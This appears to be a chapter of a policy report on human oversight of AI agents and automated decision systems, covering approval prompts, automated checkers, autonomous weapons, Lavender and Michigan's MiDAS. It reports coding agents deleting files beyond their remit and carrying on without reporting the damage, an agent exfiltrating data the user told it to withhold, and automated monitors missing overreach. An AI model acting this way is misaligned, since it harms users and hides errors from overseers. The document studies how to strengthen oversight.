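*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the others described weaknesses or demonstrated attacks. Where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered the files, 40% of cases involved permanent loss, total or partial. Where they knew how the agent reacted, in 68% of cases it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Users therefore can't rely on an agent to report the damage it does.

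Failures of user review contributed to the incident in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the request. For example, a prompt to run a setup script shows the script's name but not which files the script will change. The reports can't be used to estimate how often agents damage files, because they include only cases that somebody noticed and made public, and nobody knows how many tasks went well.

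An approval prompt also shows one step without the steps that led to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an auditor only the totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the prompt doesn't reveal that the agent is about to send data the user told it to withhold.

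### An experiment with three ways of giving permission

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) tested whether people could protect themselves better by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of emails, travel and expenses. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The participant's instructions required 11 of them. The other seven went beyond the instructions and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet, reading private messages and announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

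One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a language model had sorted the actions beforehand. It let eight run automatically and referred ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. The remaining 35 people set four rules to "allow", "ask" or "never", one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

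People who judged every step approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions. Those in the second group approved 46.1%, although the model had referred all of these actions to them. The rules did worst, allowing about 60% of the overreaching actions. After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval and about 14 points less than the automatic method, though the second difference was less certain.

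The rules failed mainly because they postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they were still prompted about most actions, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching ones they saw. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have stopped both overreaching actions without blocking anything useful, but only ten of the 35 people chose it. Participants did not know this when they wrote the rule, so "ask" may have seemed sensible. People in all three groups felt about equally in control.

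Fatigue is unlikely to explain much of this, because the whole day took the step-by-step group less than two and a half minutes. Some participants may have liked the extra help. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, whether or not the participant wanted it, and 88% of the step-by-step group approved a harmless call to the airport. Without that call, their approval rate falls to 32%. No real money or messages were at stake. The study is good evidence that asking people to write rules does not by itself set firm limits, but it provides little evidence about how people behave after months of prompts.

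### How experienced users supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's instruction and stopping.

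Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching for trouble and stepping in when needed rather than approving each action beforehand. The reasons for interrupting partly support this. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or correct the agent. But 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. An interruption rate, like an override rate, also leaves out problems the user missed.

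People also seem to supervise complex work less closely. At companies that build products on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic can see only its own customers, and it had Claude classify the records, so these numbers are approximate. Complex tasks have more steps, and approving each one becomes less practical as the number grows.

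### A model in which more prompts mean less safety

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to ask how many actions an agent should refer to a person. No people took part. Turan assumes that a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews and then gets steadily worse. The chance of judging the ℓth request correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

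where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer gets the first 25 right, has an 80% chance on the 35th, and from the 65th onwards has only a 20% chance.

Turan applied this to 125 actions of the kind a coding agent might take, most of them hard to judge. With C at 25, referring every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Referring 64% of the actions let 42% through. The software approved too many dangerous actions itself when fewer were referred, and the reviewer was too tired to catch them when more were.

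The same formula applies to the benefits agency. Suppose its agent sends an official 100 requests a day, and one of them, at a random point in the day, is dangerous. She has a 56% chance of stopping it. Now suppose an automatic filter lets through most of the harmless requests and refers only 40 to her. Her chance of stopping a dangerous request that reaches her rises to 94%. Even if the filter wrongly lets 17% of dangerous requests through, the overall chance of stopping one is 78%, compared with 56% without the filter.

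These figures depend on a fatigue curve that Turan chose rather than measured, and he says the result follows from it. In his model, reviewers never take a break, and a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. The direction of the effect is plausible, since people report skimming when requests pile up, and rare targets are hard to find even without fatigue. But the model is not a sound basis for setting a daily limit on prompts. To set one, a deployer would need to plant known bad requests at different times of day and see when its own staff begin to miss them.

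### Approving a plan, or limiting what the agent can reach

A user can approve the agent's plan once instead of approving every step. This takes one careful reading, while the user is still paying attention. But the user gives up control over whatever the plan does not mention, and an agent often has to change its plan when it finds something unexpected. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who approved an action expecting one thing and got another. The benefits agency could require the agent to stop and submit a new plan whenever it needs a tool or register that the first plan did not list.

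Limits on accounts and spending need no attention once someone has set them, and they work as fast as the agent does. The agency could let its agent read only the claims assigned to it, draft letters without sending them, and spend nothing. But limits also block useful work. Zhong and colleagues found restrictions that stopped agents from running ordinary software tests, and repeated offers to lift such restrictions pushed users to switch them off. Limits also don't prevent mistakes in the work they allow. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change a single project, and the agent changed other projects too. The Hugging Face break-in also gives deployers good reason to test whether a capable agent stays within its limits before relying on those limits.

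### Asking only before irreversible steps

Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share applied to the benefits agency's 400,000 steps, its officials would see 3,200 requests a year, or about 13 per working day, and could give each one several minutes. The agency's real share would probably be higher, because almost half of Anthropic's sample came from software work, where programmers keep old versions of their files.

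Zhong and colleagues built a file system that makes more actions reversible. It holds every change the agent makes in a separate area until the user accepts it, and asks permission only when the agent tries to open sensitive files. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a command did hidden damage. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the agent missed it, but the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

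With this approach, the user can't stop a mistake before it happens and must instead review many changes at once at the end of the task. A tired user can skim those too. Someone must also decide in advance which actions count as reversible, for the person affected as well as for the organisation, because some effects, such as the exposure of a secret that someone has already read, can't be undone.

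### Showing consequences instead of commands

If a prompt doesn't show what an action will do, the program could work out the effect and tell the user. Hossain and colleagues tested this on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. One group saw a conventional prompt and approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. A second group also saw the technical details of the action and approved 43.3%. A third saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps, and approved 32.5%. A fourth saw the same facts as the third, arranged around a sentence describing the combined effect, for instance that the attachment came from the raw invoice rows, and approved 24.2%.

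Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Also stating the consequence may or may not have helped, because the results are compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. Stating the consequence made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps.

The typical decision took 33 seconds with the consequence statement and 16 with the conventional prompt, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. People who see one unsafe request in a thousand may read far less carefully. Users also have to trust the program that writes the statement. If it misses a link between two files, the prompt will describe a harmful action as harmless and make it look safer than the bare command would.

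### Automated checking with human audit

The last alternative removes the person from most decisions. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model reads the user's instructions and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks actions that look dangerous and that the user did not authorise. It does not read the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it refers the matter to a person.

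In Anthropic's tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic considers the checker a clear improvement for people who would otherwise approve everything, but probably worse for anyone who reads each request with care.

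The benefits agency would then need an audit to find what the checker had missed, and an ordinary random sample would not be enough. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the agent's steps overreaches, or 400 a year. A checker that misses 17% lets 68 through. If auditors drew 1,000 steps at random from those the checker had allowed, they would most likely find none of the 68. They should instead examine every step that sent, deleted or paid something, plus a smaller random sample of the rest.

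Audits happen after the agent has acted, so they suit actions the agency can correct. A sensible arrangement would combine them with tight limits on the agent's accounts and a human decision before each irreversible step. The official would receive few requests, each with the relevant history. Nobody has tested this combination on benefits work, so the agency should try it on a small share of claims first.

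### Where "meaningful human control" came from

A similar problem came up earlier in the debate about autonomous weapons. Some weapons, such as ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles, must react faster than a person can, so the crew can only decide in advance when to switch them on. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over every individual attack. Diplomats took up the phrase at talks in Geneva the following year, partly because governments could support it without agreeing on what it meant.

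The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). First, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. A missile that homes in on the heat of a tank's engine will keep going if the crew surrenders, so it fails this condition in that situation even though a soldier fired it. Second, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one of its designers or users who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

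Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A system could meet both while nobody is watching it, if it reliably did what its users had good reason to want and a competent person was accountable for it. A person who approves every action may still exercise no control. The test car in Tempe had a driver behind the wheel but still failed the first condition, because its software did not account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

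The definition doesn't specify how reliably a system must respond to human reasons, and a weapon that behaved well in trials may face situations in a city that the trials didn't cover. It also leaves open whose reasons count when a commander's reasons, a designer's reasons and the law conflict.

### The allegations about Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli news sites, on Lavender, a system the Israeli military had used in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, whom the air force could then bomb, often at home. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found Lavender right about 90% of the time. The officers said the army then allowed them to adopt Lavender's lists without checking the underlying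 intelligence.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list included about 3,700 people who were not militants, and checking the target's sex would catch very few of them. The officers said the people typically listed by mistake included police officers, militants' relatives and people who had inherited a militant's phone.

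The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It described its information systems as "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

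Both accounts involve a person but differ on what that person did. The military has not published records of how long analysts spent on each name, what they looked at and how many names they rejected, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement. If the officers are right, the review would fail both of the philosophers' conditions. An analyst who checks only whether the target is a man cannot respond to evidence that he is a police officer, and it is hard to identify anyone who understood the basis for a particular strike and could answer for it. Unlike a ship's crew under missile attack, the military also chose to work at this speed. The officers said their superiors pressed them to produce more targets.

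### US policy and the international talks

Under a Pentagon directive issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US policy does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before the military fields them, but the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. The review is closer to approving a plan than to approving each step, so its value depends on how well the tests match real combat.

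In 2026 the government pushed for faster adoption of AI. In June President Trump ordered the military and the national security agencies to speed up their use of it, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the country's twelfth combatant command, as reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

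A U.S. Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but its approval does not make them law. Tan (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and argues for updating the Pentagon's existing definitions. The definition matters for oversight because a weapon that falls outside it may also escape the senior review.

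No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for one by 2026, and in December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations. The main negotiations take place in Geneva under a convention that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The expert group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Russia and the United States have resisted binding rules. The group's mandate called for a report to a review conference planned for November 2026.

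A draft that the Geneva group discussed in 2025 referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Governments with very different practices could accept those words. A government could claim that a 20-second check complied unless a treaty also specified what the person must know about a target and what they must be able to change.

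## Stopping the system and correcting past decisions

Some decisions, such as an air strike, are irreversible, but a benefits agency can correct most wrong refusals if it notices the fault early and can find the people it refused. To do this, it has to prepare before any fault appears. Michigan's unemployment agency did not, and correcting its software's fraud findings took far longer than making them.

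### How MiDAS accused people

MiDAS, the software behind Michigan's false fraud accusations, went live in October 2013, when the state was short of money. The unemployment agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and auditors thought it had missed millions of dollars in overpayments, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

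The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* describes the fixed rules that the agency wrote for the software, MiDAS. MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had said, and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose figures did not match. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, the software recorded intentional fraud, though it had no way to determine intent. Some of the multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant said the mistake was innocent.

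MiDAS usually made its findings at night. It then demanded the overpayment and a penalty of two to four times that amount. Patti Jo Cahoo's penalty was $28,380, on an alleged overpayment of $7,095. If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days or pay, MiDAS arranged to take their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review each decision the software proposed. It had also suggested telling claimants clearly that the questionnaire was mandatory. The agency's new questionnaire did not warn claimants that failing to respond would count as fraud.

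Some people lost money even though they appealed on time. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). He protested before the deadline, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned the money. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, missed his notices because they went to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended.

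### Warnings before the switch-off

MiDAS made automatic fraud findings for about 22 months. The number of appeals waiting for a judge began to rise before the launch and peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Penalties and interest from people accused of fraud also rose, from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

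Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had once run the agency, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that nobody had acted on his advice. The *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan notes that the record does not show which director he told. Sharon Moffet-Massey, director from April 2014, had authority to change the system and switched off the automatic findings around August 2015, after staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often.

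The agency kept collecting on old findings after new ones had stopped. It took money from one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, until July 2016. The head of the unit that collected overpayments had no power to stop the collections. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to halt all collection on the findings from this period until staff had reviewed each case, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

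### What the reviews found

The 93% error rate for automatic findings came from the agency's first review, which covered 22,427 cases and finished in December 2016, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). After pressure from Congressman Sander Levin, the agency agreed to review the remaining cases, including those in which staff had some involvement.

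The full results came in August 2017, two years after the system was switched off. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 fraud findings that, according to the agency, nobody had appealed. Staff overturned 85% of the 40,195 findings that software had made alone, so the widely quoted figure of 93% is too high for the whole period. They overturned 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator.

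Claimants could still owe money after a fraud finding was overturned. In most of the overturned cases, they had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. The error was still serious, because the agency had called them frauds and charged them penalties several times larger than the overpayment. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

### The settlement

Bauserman sued in September 2015, and his case went to the state supreme court twice. In 2019 the court limited the case to people whose money the agency had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, six months before he sued. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS went live. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported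 that the settlement covered about 3,200 people, which works out at about $6,250 each before any lawyers' fees.

The 2017 review had involved 49,910 people, so the settlement left out most of those MiDAS had accused. The agency's supervisors did not have to pay either, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the claimants had not shown a breach of any clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Carr reports that some claimants had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, and were still failing credit checks in 2024.

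### What a late discovery costs

The benefits agency decides about 400 claims each working day, and at an error rate of 2% it gets eight wrong. A fault that raises the error rate to 20% adds 72 wrong decisions a day. If someone checks the figures every 20 working days, and the fault begins just after a check, the agency makes about 1,440 extra wrong decisions before the next check. If nobody noticed for 22 months, as with MiDAS, it would make about 33,000.

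Checking every day would reduce this greatly, but only if the agency tracks a figure that the fault changes. Suppose it normally refuses 120 claims a day. If all 72 extra errors are wrong refusals, the count rises to 192, and a limit of one and a half times the usual number would stop the system on the first day. But if the fault causes 36 wrong refusals and 36 wrong approvals, the agency still refuses 120 claims, so the count would not show the fault.

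An official should therefore also re-decide a small random sample of claims each day. Twenty claims at 15 minutes each would take her five hours. At the normal error rate, she would find three or more errors on only about two days a year, so the agency could stop the system on any day she finds that many. The table assumes that she recognises every error.

| Error rate during the fault | Chance of reaching three errors on a given day | Average time to reach it | Extra wrong decisions by then |
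|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 23 working days | about 180 |
| 10% | 32% | 3 working days | about 100 |
| 20% | 79% | 1.3 working days | about 90 |

The smallest fault does the most damage here because it takes so long to detect. The agency could catch it sooner by also keeping a running monthly total. It could also set a lower warning level of two errors in one day, which would happen by chance about 15 times a year. Reaching that level would require the official to look for a common cause, but not to stop the system. If she recognised only 60% of errors, she would take 2.3 days on average to detect the largest fault, still much less than 20 days.

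### Who may stop it

EDPS recommends that operators have "stop-the-line" authority, meaning they can halt the whole system without penalty when they suspect a widespread fault. Its checklist has no suggested numbers for warning levels or plan for working by hand, so a deployer has to add both.

At the benefits agency, the system's owner can already switch it off, but a fault may appear when she is asleep or on holiday. The agency should name a duty officer for every hour the software runs and give that person written authority to switch it off too. The officer should practise doing so, because an untested stop procedure may fail when it is needed. At Knight Capital, the router kept trading while engineers looked for the fault.

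The officer also needs to be able to stop approvals, refusals and debt collection separately, and an order to stop has to reach everyone who acts on the system's decisions. In January 2017, during Michigan's review, the agency went to court to prevent Cahoo from clearing her debt through bankruptcy, and about a month later it issued a new decision in her case. The manager of the unit that prepared such files said she did not know of any problems with the automated findings.

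Restarting should be harder than stopping. The officer can stop the system on a suspicion, but the owner should approve a restart only after staff have rerun old claims with known answers and confirmed that the system decides them correctly.

### Deciding claims by hand

Before automation, the imaginary agency's 50 officials each decided eight claims a day. If it has kept ten people who can still do the work, they can decide 80 of the 400 claims that arrive each day. After four weeks without the software, 6,400 people would be waiting.

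The agency should therefore decide in advance whose claims come first, such as those of people with no other income, and record that information where staff can find it without the software. It could also make provisional payments to people who have waited longer than a set time. The ten officials should decide some claims by hand in normal weeks to stay in practice.

### When stopping harms people who are waiting

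Halting a system can hurt the people it serves. A Michigan claimant whose payments were late during the pandemic told Bridge Michigan, "My landlord just had to deal with it." A deployer that stops a system too readily could leave thousands of people with late payments in order to protect a few dozen.

The benefits agency can compare the two harms. Suppose the fault causes 72 wrong refusals a day and takes five working days to repair. If the agency halts everything, the first day's 400 claimants wait five days, the next day's wait four, and so on, for a total of 6,000 days of waiting. If it lets the system run, it wrongly refuses 360 people. Halting does less harm if those 360 people would each wait more than about 17 days for a correction.

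A longer repair weakens the case for a complete halt, because the queue grows every day and the people in it wait longer. If the repair took 20 days, claimants would wait 84,000 days in total, and the break-even point would rise to 58 days. With a smaller fault causing only eight wrong refusals a day, the break-even point would be 150 days even for a five-day repair. These figures assume that nobody decides claims by hand, that the software clears the queue as soon as it restarts, and that every day of waiting is equally bad. An appeal at INSS takes 278 days on average, well above all three break-even points, and people who never appeal may wait for ever.

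A partial stop usually avoids the dilemma. If the fault affects only refusals, the agency can let the software keep approving claims and hold the refusals for officials to review. People who should receive money still get it promptly, and people whose claims would have been correctly refused only wait longer for an answer. If the software ends existing payments, stopping it should leave those payments running.

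The objection was weak in Michigan. Pausing the fraud findings and seizures would have delayed money going to the state and let some real fraud through for a while. A deployer can therefore set a low threshold for stopping steps that take money from people and a higher one for stopping steps that pay them.

### Notice, reasons and appeals

A person affected by a decision may spot an error that no warning level would reveal, such as the wrong sex recorded in a register. Tom Crick, a British government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, argues that a deployer should treat notice, reasons, challenge and redress as part of the same system as monitoring and intervention (Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*).

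Notice works only if it reaches the person. Michigan's agency agreed to send fraud decisions by post as well as email (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). The notice must also give reasons the person can check. MiDAS explained why the agency thought it had overpaid someone, but not why it thought the person had lied. At the benefits agency, a refusal letter could list the facts the software used, so a claimant would see "sex: male" and know what to dispute.

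An appeal should also suspend the decision's effects where possible, which would have protected Bauserman's tax refund. The 2017 agreement included a commitment to delay collection while an appeal was pending.

### Why appeals miss most errors

If the benefits agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 5% of them appeal, those appeals will reveal at most 50 of the errors. The other 950 people may not understand the letter, may assume the computer is right, or may be too ill or busy to appeal.

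Michigan provides a rare check on how many wrong decisions appeals correct, because staff at its unemployment agency later reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. They overturned 43,928 of them, while appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. Even if all those appeals succeeded, they corrected at most about a tenth of the wrong findings. The share is approximate because the agency pulled about 8,500 flagged cases back from the appeal judges in 2015 to recheck them itself (FOX 17, 2015), and it is unclear how it later counted them.

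The success rate of appeals is also a poor measure of error. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers private insurance plans for older and disabled Americans, which often require approval before treatment. Patients appealed 11.5% of refusals, and insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of those. About 9% of all refusals therefore changed on appeal, and nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and an insurer may also change a decision because the doctor sent new documents. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* gives newer success rates of 67% for appeals in these plans and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace.

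The estate of patient Gene B. Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth, a large American insurer, over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth. They say the tool predicts how much care older patients will need after leaving hospital. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgement, knowing that the tool had a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of patients would appeal.

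UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies these allegations. The company has also said that "Coverage decisions are only made by medical directors – not by AI", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. The court has dismissed most of the claims. In March 2026, it ordered the company to disclose a wide range of information about its use of the tool, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The remaining claims had not reached trial by September 2026.

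The complaint supports the 90% figure with the plaintiffs' belief that more than 90% of refusals are reversed on appeal. The 0.2% appeal rate comes from KFF research on marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance from the Medicare plans in the case. Even if both figures were right for UnitedHealth, they would not give an error rate. Of 100,000 refusals, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. The other 99,800 could be nearly all right or nearly all wrong. To find out, someone would have to audit a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

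Appeals are more useful as a warning. A sudden rise in their number should prompt a check, and so should a single successful appeal if the reason for it could apply to other people.

### Reopening every affected decision

By May 2017 Michigan's staff had overturned 6,872 of the findings that involved an investigator. In 72% of these, the agency had averaged someone's wages over a quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Robodebt averaged yearly income in much the same mistaken way.

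A deployer that finds such a fault should reopen every decision the fault could have affected, whether or not the person complained. The deployer wrote or bought the rule and holds the records, while the people affected usually don't know that anyone else received the same letter.

A deployer can find the decisions it needs to correct only if it has stored the facts the software used, the version of the rule, the result, and whether a person changed anything. MiDAS kept part of such a record, writing "batch" beside each step it took automatically. When an agency witness testified that an examiner had decided Mendyk's case, the court noted that "batch" appeared beside the decisions. The software had completed the steps within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

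If the fault that raised its error rate to 20% lasted 20 days, the benefits agency would have to reopen 8,000 decisions, about 1,600 of them wrong. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 2,000 hours. With the usual catch rate and false override rate, officials would spend about two hours for each error they removed, compared with 114 hours when they check every claim in an ordinary year. If the records show that only 2,500 claims passed through the faulty rule, the review would take 625 hours. Waiting for appeals would take much less staff time, but at a 5% appeal rate it would reveal at most 80 of the 1,600 errors.

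Before the agency starts correcting these decisions, it should suspend any collection based on them. It should then begin with the cases of people who are losing money now. Some claimants will have gained from the fault. The agency can correct their future payments, but it would be unfair to charge them penalties for its own mistake.

A correction also has to reach people who may have moved. When Michigan's agency mailed Mendyk a new decision in October 2016, the letter came back as undeliverable. The benefits agency should pay what it owes into the account it already has for the claimant, without waiting for a reply. It should also tell any court, tax office or credit agency that acted on the first decision that the decision was wrong.
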